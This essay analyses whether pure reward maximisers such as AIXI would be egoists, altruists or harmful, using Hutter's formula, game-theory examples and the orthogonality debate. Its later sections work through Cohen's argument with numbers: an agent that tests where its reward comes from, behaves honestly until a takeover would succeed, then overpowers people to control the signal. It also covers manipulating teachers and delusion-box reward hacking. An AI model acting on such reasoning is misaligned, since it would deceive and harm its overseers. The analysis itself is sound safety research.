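# Would pure reward maximisers be egoists, altruists or harmful to others?

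## The question and the kind of agent it concerns

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system with a number, the reward, which goes up when the system does well and down when it does badly. A pure reward maximiser is the limiting case, an agent whose only goal is to maximise the expected total of the reward signal it receives. The best-known formal example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical definition of a maximally intelligent agent. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but its definition is complete, so one can ask what such an agent would do and hope, at least in principle, to prove the answer.

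In two papers from February 2012, Hutter raised but did not pursue the question of whether pure reward maximisers would be "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers" or friendly. He added the phrase "altruism as extended ego(t)ism" in brackets after the friendly option.

### Two settings and an unanswered question

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagines a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO with an AIXI brain. Its observations come from a camera, a microphone and other sensors, and its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors of its limbs. Part of its reward depends on its own condition, such as its battery level and the state of its body parts, and part comes from one or more teachers who reward and punish it. The robot starts out knowing practically nothing about the world, so it needs a teacher at first; otherwise, Hutter remarks, it would run out of battery.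 He then imagines releasing it into society, and adds that many of the answers about how it would behave probably depend on its upbringing.

The second setting is a virtual world with no built-in teachers, described in Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Its inhabitants, uploaded human minds or artificial ones, compete for resources while the computing power available to each keeps growing. Hutter expects this pressure to turn the population into a society of agents that come as close to AIXI as their computing power allows. Each agent's neighbours are then its equals, whereas the robot's neighbours are people, who are presumably less capable than the robot but control part of its reward. Because of this difference, an argument that works in one setting may well fail in the other.

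Beside the question about attitude, Hutter lists a number of others, and for several of them he ventures a short answer.

| Question | Answer ventured | Ground given |
|---|---|---|
| Will it listen to and trust a teacher? | Yes, or likely yes | It learns faster that way |
| Will it take drugs, that is, hack its own reward system? | Likely no | Death would make its long-term reward small |
| Will it copy itself or procreate? | Likely yes | Only if it believes that clones or descendants serve its goals |
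| Will it commit suicide? | Likely yes or no, depending on upbringing | Belief in heaven promises maximal reward forever, belief in hell minimal reward |
| Will it improve itself? | Likely yes | More reward |
| Will it manipulate or threaten teachers to get more reward? | Likely yes | None in 2012 |
| Is it an egoist, a psychopath or a killer, or is it friendly? | None | None |

The robot paper lists manipulation without giving an answer; only the paper about the virtual society gives one. Hutter had already set out the reasoning behind that answer in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), where he observed that a sufficiently intelligent agent may increase its reward by psychologically manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He thought any intelligence superior to humans could do this, not only AIXI, and called it a general sociological problem that successful AI would cause.

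All the reasons in the table depend on whether something would raise the agent's total reward over its lifetime. This test alone does not settle the agent's attitude to others. Whether kindness or harm would raise its reward more depends on who else is around, what they can do in return and how the agent gets its reward, and the question specifies none of this. Hutter gives neither an answer nor an argument on this point. He does not define "egoist", "psychopath" or "altruism", or explain how altruism could be an extension of egoism. He says that most of the questions on the list are open, but thinks that because AIXI is completely formal, it might be possible to settle rigorously whether such an agent would be benign to humans and to its own kind, or would kill or enslave humans.

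### How AIXI chooses an action

The agent's life consists of cycles, numbered from 1 to *m*. In cycle *k* the agent takes an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement. The environment, which is everything outside the agent that turns its actions into observations and rewards, replies with an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, a real number. Then the next cycle starts. Rewards can be very sparse: in chess, +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. AIXI picks its action in cycle *k* by this rule:

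$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

Each program *q* is a complete hypothesis about the environment. Given the agent's actions, it computes all the observations and rewards that follow. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The condition under the last sum admits only programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, produce exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. Part of that sequence has already happened, so the condition excludes any program that would have produced a different past. AIXI learns only by excluding programs in this way.

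Many programs fit the observations so far, and AIXI weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

The square bracket contains the agent's goal, which is the sum of the rewards from the present cycle to the last. To the left of the bracket, each $\sum$ averages over the observations and rewards that might come next, and each max picks the best action in response. They alternate because the agent will see the outcome of one cycle before it has to act in the next, so it plans for every possible sequence of outcomes until the end of its life. The "arg" in front means that the rule returns the best action rather than the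 expected total reward.

The lifetime *m* can be very large, but it has to be finite in this version of the formula. One reason is that an infinite sum of rewards may not converge. Another is that immortality makes the agent lazy, in the sense that it never gets round to the rewarding part. Hutter shows this with an agent that can earn *l* days of holiday by working $\sqrt{l}$ days in a row, where only the holidays bring reward. With 110 days to live, its best plan is to work for 10 days and take the remaining 100 off. The longer it lives, the longer it should work first, so an agent that lives forever keeps postponing the holiday and collects no reward. Hutter also considered letting later rewards count for less, but every such discount introduces its own time scale, which needs justifying. The lifetime matters for the agent's attitude to others because a favour that is returned only after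 cycle *m* is a pure loss to the agent.

Suppose, unrealistically, that only two programs fit AIXI's experience so far. In the first, which is 10 bits long, helping a neighbour now loses AIXI 1 unit of reward, and the neighbour later gives back 3. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the neighbour gives nothing back. The first program is 2 bits shorter, so it has four times the weight, and the weights after rescaling are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected gain from helping is 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 units, so AIXI helps. If the lengths were swapped, the expected gain would be 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4, and AIXI would not help. Neither calculation includes the benefit to the neighbour.

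AIXI represents people, animals and rival machines only inside the candidate programs *q*. Such a program may contain a very detailed simulation of a person, including their feelings, but the formula uses only the observations and rewards it produces. Hutter intended this asymmetry. He wrote that humans would eventually be the environment, and that they want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong, "not the other way round". He also treats an opponent in a game as part of the environment. AIXI should learn to play optimally against a perfect opponent, and it can detect and exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect one. So there is no reason to expect AIXI to be bad at understanding other minds.

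The society of AIXIs raises a technical difficulty, which Hutter had pointed out in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable. A second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, so the formula as it stands does not properly cover this setting, and various results about how well AIXI learns no longer apply. Hutter adds that a different set of hypotheses does not obviously help, because the agent built on a given set seems to fall outside that set in most cases and perhaps in all. He thought that a satisfactory solution should be worth a Nobel prize or a Turing award. The difficulty does not arise for the robot among humans if human minds are computable, which Hutter assumes.

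### Motive and behaviour

Hutter's alternatives mix descriptions of what an agent does ("killer" and "friendly") with a description of why it does it ("egoist"). A landlord who repairs the roof only to keep collecting rent is an egoist towards the tenants, but the repair still benefits them.

Suppose the agent's motive is to maximise *R* + *wG*, where *R* is its own expected reward, *G* is the good of some other being, and *w* is the weight the agent gives to that good as an end in itself.

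- If *w* is zero, the agent is an egoist: the good of others counts only as a means to its own reward.
- If *w* is positive, the agent has an altruistic motive.
- If *w* is negative, it has a hostile motive. It will give up some of its own reward just to see the other worse off.

An agent is indifferent if it gives no intrinsic weight to the good or harm of others, whatever its goal. Egoists are indifferent in this sense. So is a machine whose only goal is to compute more digits of pi, but it is not an egoist because it does not pursue its own reward.

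Whatever its motive, an agent behaves altruistically when it acts so that others benefit at some immediate loss to itself, and with hostility when it acts so that others come to harm. An egoist can therefore behave either way. In the neighbour example, two bits of program length determined whether the same agent, with the same goal, helped.

An agent could then be both egoist and friendly, so "Egoist or friendly?" is not a real choice. Hutter's bracket presumably hints at this. Extended egoism is the idea that an agent serving only itself will act altruistically. This might happen because the good of others serves the agent's own good, or because others in some sense count as part of the agent.

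"Psychopath" is the most awkward of Hutter's words, because only some of its meaning carries over to the agent. In people it refers to a cluster of traits, usually including a lack of empathy and remorse, a readiness to deceive and manipulate, and often impulsiveness. One can sensibly ask whether the agent gives any weight to the harm it does, and whether it would deceive or threaten people whenever that increases its reward. The emotional part does not carry over, because the formula contains nothing about feelings, and Hutter leaves the question of AIXI's consciousness to philosophers. Impulsiveness is also the wrong description for an agent that plans every action through to the end of its life. The word does not imply cruelty either, since an agent that takes satisfaction in the suffering of others has a negative *w*, while one that is merely unconcerned has a *w* of zero. The claim that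 remains is roughly that the agent is an egoist that models other people well and has no scruples about using them, which may be bad enough but is narrower than the clinical word suggests.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard tool for studying when egoists cooperate is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other is about to do. Take the following payoffs, with the first number in each cell going to the row player:

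| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets one unit more by defecting, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). So two egoists who play a single round both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Repetition changes this if the opponent reacts to what the agent does. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, studied a simplified relative of AIXI in repeated games. One opponent they discuss is "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. They note that cooperating with tit for tat is a good long-term strategy even though defecting is better in every single round. Over ten rounds with the payoffs above, an agent that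 always defects earns 13 (4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine), while one that always cooperates earns 30. The best possible result is 31, which an agent gets by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, when tit for tat can no longer respond.

The agent's choice depends on how far ahead it looks. If it looks one round ahead, it defects, because defecting brings 4 and cooperating brings 3. If it looks two rounds ahead, it cooperates first, because cooperating and then defecting brings a total of 7, while defecting twice brings 5. Poland and Hutter let their agent look up to eight rounds ahead. In a variant where this number counts down, they stopped at two, because an agent that considers only the next payoff can break up a run of cooperation.

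The game also shows that agents with different motives can behave alike. With these payoffs, an agent that gives the other player's payoff more than a third of the weight it gives its own (a *w* above 1/3) does better by its own values if it cooperates, even in a single round and whatever the other player does. Against tit for tat, such an altruist cooperates in all ten rounds. An egoist who knows the opponent's strategy and the length of the game cooperates in the first nine, so an observer could not tell the two apart from those rounds.

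## The view that such an agent is an egoist by construction

The simplest answer to Hutter's question is that AIXI is an egoist by construction, because it maximises a sum of its own rewards. The welfare of other beings is not part of that sum, so it can affect the agent's choice only by changing the rewards the agent expects.

Suppose AIXI must choose between a plan under which its neighbours flourish and one under which they starve, and both give it the same chances of the same rewards. Its formula assigns the plans the same value, so only a rule for breaking ties decides between them. If starvation brought a thousandth of a unit more reward, AIXI would choose it. An altruistic agent would break the tie by letting the neighbours flourish, and a hostile one by letting them starve. AIXI's *w*, the weight it gives to their good, is therefore exactly zero.

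The corresponding claim about people, psychological egoism, is controversial. It holds that people ultimately want only their own benefit, and want the good of others only as a means to it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, most philosophers reject the thesis, but introspection cannot refute it because people often do not know their own motives. Researchers therefore look for indirect evidence, such as the finding that 14-month-old children spontaneously help someone who seems to be in need. A defender of the thesis can still reply that children are born expecting to gain from helping. AIXI's goal can be known without such evidence, because it is part of AIXI's definition.

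The argument also holds whatever AIXI believes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which restates the theory, explains that the agent does not know the reward function at the start and treats every computable reward function as a hypothesis. So AIXI may begin with no idea whether generosity or theft earns more reward. It can learn which does, but it cannot come to value generosity for its own sake, because its formula has it maximise only reward.

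### A neighbour who may retaliate

Suppose that AIXI and a neighbour come across a resource, and that only two programs fit AIXI's history. If AIXI takes the whole resource, the neighbour retaliates under the first program, which is 10 bits long, but not under the second, which is 12 bits long. The programs' weights are again 0.8 and 0.2. Taking the whole resource brings AIXI 10 units of reward, minus 20 if the neighbour retaliates. Sharing it brings 2 units under either program.

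| | Neighbour retaliates (weight 0.8) | Neighbour does not (weight 0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take** | −10 | 10 | −6 |
| **Share** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

AIXI shares, and it looks considerate to anyone watching. Then it observes something that the 10-bit program rules out, for instance that the neighbour has lost its only means of striking back, which leaves only the 12-bit program. Taking is now worth 10 and sharing still 2, so AIXI takes the resource, although its goal has not changed. It does not need to be certain that the neighbour won't retaliate, because taking has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of retaliation is below 40%.

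If the same choice keeps coming up, AIXI may not wait for such an observation. Suppose that retaliation reduces the agent's reward by 20 each time and has no lasting effects. Taking the resource once yields 8 units less on average than sharing (−6 instead of 2), but there is a 20% chance of discovering that the neighbour is harmless, and then every later round brings 10 instead of 2. This chance is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 units per later round, which outweighs the initial loss if more than five rounds follow. With seven or more rounds in total, AIXI would therefore take the resource in the first round to find out whether the neighbour retaliates.

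An altruist might behave differently. If taking leaves the neighbour 10 units worse off than sharing, an agent with a *w* above 0.8 shares even with a neighbour who cannot hit back. A moderately altruistic agent, with a *w* of 0.5, still takes, because taking is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar test for people, which the philosopher Michael Slote discussed in 1964. He considered a theory of learning on which people acquire concern for others only because it has brought them rewards, and the concern should die out once the rewards stop.

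Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives a corporate version of the example. The head of a company tells an AI system, which understands society better than any human, to maximise profits. The system may calculate that killing and stealing would have legal consequences that lower profits, but if it can find a way to avoid those consequences, it will kill and steal. Hibbard proposes putting social norms into the instructions themselves, because the threat of punishment works only while the system cannot escape it.

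The example makes AIXI look more predictable than it is, because the weights depend on the choice of universal prior, which determines which programs count as short. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior" of Leike and Hutter. An agent with this prior strongly believes that it will get zero reward forever if it ever departs from a particular policy, which can be any computable one. If that policy were lifelong generosity, AIXI would share with everybody, including neighbours who obviously cannot retaliate, but only because it expects to lose reward otherwise.

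### When the reward tracks someone else's good

It may seem odd to call an agent self-interested if its reward is, say, a hospital patient's health score. The reward is the agent's own, but it goes up when the patient gets better.

The Anglican clergyman Joseph Butler gave the classic discussion of this kind of puzzle in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). Butler considered the argument that people always act from self-love because the desires they satisfy are always their own. He agreed that love of one's neighbour is one's own affection, but so is hatred, and people have brought certain ruin on themselves for the sake of either. If all this counted as self-love, we would have no words for the difference between coolly calculating one's own advantage and acting from revenge or friendship. Every desire belongs to the person who has it, so whether it is self-interested depends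 on its object.

Butler also argued, more ambitiously, that people want external things themselves and not just the pleasure they bring. His reason was that eating food gives more pleasure than swallowing a stone only because people already have an appetite for food. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that this does not follow, since a desire for pleasure may cause the desire for food. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, rejects two ways of rescuing the argument. One is from Lord Kames, an 18th-century Scottish jurist, who claimed that nobody can expect pleasure from a good deed unless they already want to do it. Tilley thinks the stone argument is still useful because it blocks a popular argument that pleasure is the only thing people desire for its own sake.

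AIXI escapes the stone argument altogether. Its reward does not depend on any earlier appetite, because the environment simply sends a number. If swallowing stones brings 10 and eating food brings 0, AIXI will swallow stones. The point about ownership does apply to it, and it shows that the word "own" in "own reward" proves nothing by itself. One has to ask what the agent is after, and there are at least two possibilities:

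$$\text{signal:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k r_k\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{quantity in the world:}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k u(s_k)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value and $r_k$ is the health score that arrives in cycle *k*. The patient's condition is $s_k$, which the agent infers from everything it has observed, and *u* measures how good that condition is. As long as the monitor works, an agent with either objective gives the same treatment. If the monitor jams and shows perfect health for the rest of the agent's life, the signal maximiser no longer has a reason to treat the patient, because it will get the same rewards whatever it does. The other agent notices that the patient looks pale and continues treatment. Its motive is fully altruistic, since it pursues only the patient's good.

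Hibbard (2012) introduced objectives of this type as model-based utility functions, which the designer defines in terms of structures in the agent's learned model of the world. This requires assumptions about the world, so the approach does not work in arbitrary environments, as AIXI is supposed to, but Hibbard expects it to work for agents that humans design to act in the physical world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) illustrates the idea with his own motives. He does not become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts, using his model of the world, that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him, and he cares about these now. The agent needs an accurate model. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair, and an agent with a poor model of the patient could do a lot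 of damage despite having good motives.

There is also a way to keep the reward signal but give it a different role. Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose agents that use rewards to learn a utility function, much as a nurse uses a thermometer to find out whether a patient has a fever. The reading is evidence about the patient, and a low reading is not what the nurse is trying to achieve. (Everitt and Hutter wanted to remove the incentive for reward tampering, where an agent takes control of the process that produces its reward.)

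An agent can care about others, even if it learns from rewards, but an agent that cares about others is not a pure reward maximiser. AIXI with the health score as its reward would treat the patient well only as long as the score matched the patient's health. Whether designers could make this connection last, or turn it into real care, depends on training and reward design.

An agent that pursues something in the world, rather than its reward signal, is not necessarily kind. Silver and colleagues suggested in *Reward is enough* that a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would need social intelligence, for example to encourage young children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022) objects in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could instead destroy all the sources of mess, including the children, their parents and the pets. This objection applies whether the robot values the reward signal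 or cleanliness itself. In the second case, the robot would not be an egoist, but it would still be indifferent to the family.

A more radical version of the objection is that the distinction between signal and world makes no difference, because every goal is a form of reward maximisation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) discuss this claim, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. On this hypothesis, all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a received signal. A saint would then be a reward maximiser too, and calling an agent a reward maximiser would not imply that it is an egoist. Butler's answer still seems right: we cannot learn which motive an agent has from a description that fits every possible motive. The hypothesis is also less well supported here than elsewhere,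 because the results behind it typically assume that the present state of the world contains everything relevant to what happens next. Wyeth and Hutter note that this assumption fails in AIXI's setting. They treat AIXI as the special case of an agent that maximises an external signal, and extend the theory to agents that assign a utility to each possible history of their interaction with the environment.

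### An egoist without interests

AIXI may also have no interests of its own to put first. Butler associated self-love with sentient creatures that can reflect on their own happiness. He distinguished it from passions such as ambition, which aim at a particular external thing whether or not it is good for the person. By this standard AIXI resembles a miser who ruins his health for a growing pile of coins. Bernard Williams gives the example, repeated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in the cathedral. The madman might even provide for it in his will, in which case he would not be there to enjoy it. His desire is neither egoistic nor altruistic, because it has nothing to do with anyone's well-being. Perhaps the same is true of a desire for high numbers on an input channel.

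The encyclopedia adds that an egoistic desire has to represent the person who benefits as oneself. Suppose a man sees someone whose hair is on fire and wants to help, without realising that he is looking into a mirror. His desire counts as concern for another, although he is the one who would benefit. AIXI may have no concept of itself. Hutter leaves open whether it is self-aware even in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself that includes aspects of its own algorithm. The formula does not seem to need such a concept to add up the rewards in the agent's future inputs.

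Part of the reward of Hutter's humanoid robot depends on its battery level and the condition of its body. A robot that looks after its battery and limbs at everyone else's expense comes quite close to the ordinary idea of an egoist. One could also argue that AIXI has interests because it has a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar reply to Butler. Someone who benefits from playing hockey may have to want to play it for its own sake, but the egoist can answer that getting such things is part of that person's welfare. If AIXI's welfare likewise consists in getting reward, it does not need feelings to have a welfare. Many people would find this account of welfare too undemanding, and AIXI's formula cannot settle the matter.

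The objection may well be right about the ordinary meaning of "egoist". But even if AIXI has no interests, it is indifferent to others in the same way as the machine that computes digits of pi. Its *w* is still zero, and the neighbour who cannot retaliate still loses the resource. Whether AIXI has interests probably matters more for how people should treat it, since frustrating an agent without interests does it no harm.

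### What moral insight could change

AIXI would presumably know a great deal about morality. To predict people, it has to predict what they will condemn, and it might write better ethics papers than any philosopher if rewarded for them. Some authors doubt that such an intelligent agent could remain indifferent to morality. Their view conflicts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, according to which more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung examines two arguments against the thesis, or at least against its spirit.

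One argument is that moral reasoning is not separate from reasoning in general. Müller and Cannon argue that if humans can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence can too, and it should recognise that making as many paperclips as possible is not a worthwhile goal. Railton adds empirical evidence, such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. He thinks that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. He does not claim that an amoral superintelligence is impossible, only that it is unlikely.

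Dung replies that these points are about abilities, while the orthogonality thesis is about goals. An agent that wants only paperclips may be able to reconsider this goal, but it normally has no motive to change it, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Humans do revise their goals, but Dung suggests that their truly final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not entirely convincing, since hunger strikers act against the drive for food for something they apparently care about more. Dung also suggests that humans and AI systems may simply differ in this respect, which seems safer.

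The other argument, from Häggström, combines three claims: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (a strong form of moral internalism). If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what is right and want to do it. Realism and internalism both have substantial support among specialists in the foundations of ethics. In the 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41% towards internalism, although Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

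Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh them. A superintelligence might not meet that condition. But Dung thinks that even the strong version is not enough for Häggström's argument, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. An amoralist argues expertly about right and wrong but feels no inclination to act accordingly. Strong internalists do not deny that such people could exist, but say that amoralists do not make genuine moral judgements, perhaps because they use "ought" only to report what others would say. Dung remarks that it is not comforting to conclude, by the same reasoning, that a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone was not judging sincerely.

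The case against moral insight is even stronger for AIXI than for Dung's paperclip maker, because we can check where a moral truth could enter AIXI's formula. It could enter only through the programs *q*, and only if it affected the observations and rewards they produce. If people punish theft because they believe it is wrong, AIXI has to take their belief into account and may share for that reason. It would also act justly if it came to believe in a god who rewards the just. A moral truth without any such effects would not change the value of any action. It might be true that AIXI ought to share with the neighbour who cannot retaliate, and AIXI might correctly predict that every human witness would say so, but taking would still be worth 10 and sharing 2. AIXI also could not reason its way to a better goal, since its formula has no step for judging whether the sum of rewards is a good goal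 and replacing it.

Müller and Cannon think that the usual argument for existential risk needs a sense of "intelligence" on which the orthogonality thesis is false. The theory of AIXI uses a different sense. *From AGI to ASI* explains that an agent's universal intelligence is its expected total reward over all computable environments and tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones, and that AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. This measure ignores whether the tasks are worth doing, so the theory assumes that goals are independent of intelligence and does not show that this is true of minds. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes good judgement about ends can deny that AIXI is intelligent, but AIXI would still treat the neighbour the same way.

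Dung also offers some evidence from existing systems. Reinforcement learning can make a system very good at maximising more or less any reward function, including silly ones. Some systems that play video games have found ways to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles. But these systems have narrow skills, and Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If it could not, there would be some limits on the goals that generally capable trained systems could have, and Railton might be right about them. This would not affect AIXI, because its goal comes from its definition and not from training.

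## The view that it would harm others to control its reward

An agent that gives others no weight harms them only when doing so raises its reward. In the earlier example, AIXI harmed a neighbour to get a resource they both wanted. The people who supply an agent's reward are at greater risk than that neighbour because they control the only thing the agent wants. If the agent can take over the reward signal and they might take it back, harming them could raise its reward.

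Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in how its reward is provided. They analyse an idealised agent that learns what its goal is from its observations. Those observations can never show it whether the goal is the reward itself or the state of the world that the reward is meant to report. If people send it a large reward because they are satisfied with the state of the world, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. Cohen explains the argument step by step in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

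### The box and the camera

Cohen sets aside the problem that designers often reward the wrong thing. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always correctly shows how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The designers hope the agent will learn which actions increase the number, and so make the world better.

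To do this, the agent has to work out where its reward comes from. At least two hypotheses fit everything it has observed:

- The reward equals the number that the box displays. Cohen calls this the distal model, because the box is some distance away from the agent's own computation.
- The reward equals the number that the camera sees. He calls this the proximal model.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so past data fit both models equally well. But the best plan under the distal model is to improve the world, while under the proximal model it is to control what the camera sees.

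The agent can test the models by making the two numbers differ. In Cohen's example, it puts a sheet of paper with another number in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.6, the paper shows 1 and the agent receives a reward of 1, the distal model is wrong. The agent can't receive 0.6 in this set-up, because its reward is always the number the camera passes on. Other models place the source of reward even closer to the agent, for instance in the wire behind the camera. They make little difference to the argument, since they also identify the reward with a physical process that the agent might control.

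Whether the test is worth its cost depends on how long the agent has left. Suppose that honest work earns 0.6 units per cycle, that control of the camera's view would earn 1 if the proximal model is true, and that the test costs the agent one cycle's work. If *p* is the probability it gives to the proximal model and *n* is the number of cycles remaining after the test, testing pays when

$$0.4\,p\,n > 0.6, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n > \frac{1.5}{p}.$$

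With *p* = 0.5, four remaining cycles are enough. The reasoning is the same as when AIXI took the neighbour's resource to find out whether the neighbour would retaliate.

Suppose the test has refuted the distal model and the agent has 1,000 cycles left. Honest work would earn it 600 units. If it took over the camera's view immediately, people might notice after 10 cycles and switch it off, so it would earn only 10. If it first spent 100 cycles, without any reward, making sure that nobody could interfere, it could then collect 1 unit in each of the other 900 cycles. This third plan earns the most. Even if the attempt might fail and leave the agent with nothing, it earns more on average than honest work as long as the probability of failure is below one third. The people the agent has to overpower affect this calculation only by changing that probability.

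An agent with 200 cycles left would do better to keep working, which earns 120 units, than to secure the signal, which earns at most 100. With these numbers, the takeover starts to yield more than working at a lifetime of 250 cycles.

### Six assumptions

Cohen does not claim that every reward maximiser would behave like this. He says the argument moves our uncertainty about the future into its six assumptions.

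| | Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents that someone designs to violate it |
| 3 | It does not consider the distal model vastly more plausible from the start | Chess programs |
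| 4 | Experiments are cheap | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| 5 | Some available course of action would secure the signal against everybody else | Agents in a sealed environment |
| 6 | A sufficiently advanced agent beats a weaker opponent if winning is possible | Agents that are not much more capable than people |

For AIXI, the first two assumptions hold by definition. Cohen argues that other advanced agents will need the same abilities. He imagines an agent that plays each video game fifty times before moving on to the next. To do well, it has to quickly guess what might bring reward in the new game, test its guesses and use the remaining rounds to act on the best one. The sixth assumption is hard to dispute because it is close to what "more advanced" means.

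The third assumption is more doubtful. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that evaluates the game. The program also has no obvious way to test which hypothesis is true by making chess moves. Cohen therefore expects the assumption to fail for chess but to hold for an agent whose work already requires a detailed understanding of cameras and computers, since the proximal model adds little complexity for such an agent.

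We can calculate from AIXI's weights how strong a bias towards the distal model would have to be. If the proximal program is 10 bits longer, its probability is about one in a thousand, and the test is worthwhile once AIXI has more than about 1,500 cycles left. If it is 30 bits longer, AIXI needs about 1.6 billion cycles, or roughly five years at ten cycles a second. Each extra bit only doubles the required lifetime. A moderate bias would therefore protect people from a short-lived agent but not from one that plans for centuries.

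One of the podcast's hosts suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the agent would need some signal for "does not count", such as a button. A slightly modified proximal model, in which reward is what the camera records when nobody is pressing the button, would fit the new data just as well. He thought that many such interventions might eventually make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and said he would be interested in research on this.

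The fifth assumption seems to me the easiest to doubt, because it is mainly about the world rather than the agent. Cohen says that with a rich enough set of actions it is *probably* possible to take over the world, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find out how. A host objected that large groups of people have tried and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard, but he did not think two rival systems would keep each other in check indefinitely, since one might, for instance, win people's trust and turn them against the other.

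On this argument, an agent that cannot take over would behave well. Cohen doubts that a somewhat less advanced agent would try a smaller intervention, because people would switch it off as soon as it did anything that looked bad. An agent that understands this has a reason to keep working honestly until it expects a takeover to succeed. A long record of good conduct would then be weak evidence about what the agent will do when it becomes more powerful.

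### Hutter's guess and the delusion box

In 2012, Hutter guessed that AIXI would likely not hack its reward system, but he also referred readers to a 2011 paper that suggests the opposite, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The paper introduces the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent change its own inputs. Everything the environment sends to the agent passes through the box. At first the box changes nothing, but part of each action the agent takes is a program for the box, so the agent can decide what it will observe.

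Ring and Orseau consider four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it choose the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward signal | Yes, to set its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, preferably soon | Yes, if faking success is quicker than achieving it |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of correct predictions | Yes, to make its inputs predictable |
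| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | No, at least not consistently |

For the reward-seeking agent they derive a threshold. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let *P* be the probability that a delusion box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the reward the agent expects per cycle if it does not use the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since the agent gets a reward of 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes that the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

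$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is about 67% if honest work brings a reward of 0.5, and about 91% if it brings 0.9. A higher reward for honest work makes the agent more cautious about the box, but does not stop it once it is sure enough that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent chooses the box because its goal refers only to its observations, and the box lets it give itself the observations it would have if it had succeeded. Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions, which refer to the world instead, partly in response to this result. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it learns nothing from inputs it wrote itself. This does not make it friendly, because it could learn a lot from experiments that nobody would consent to.

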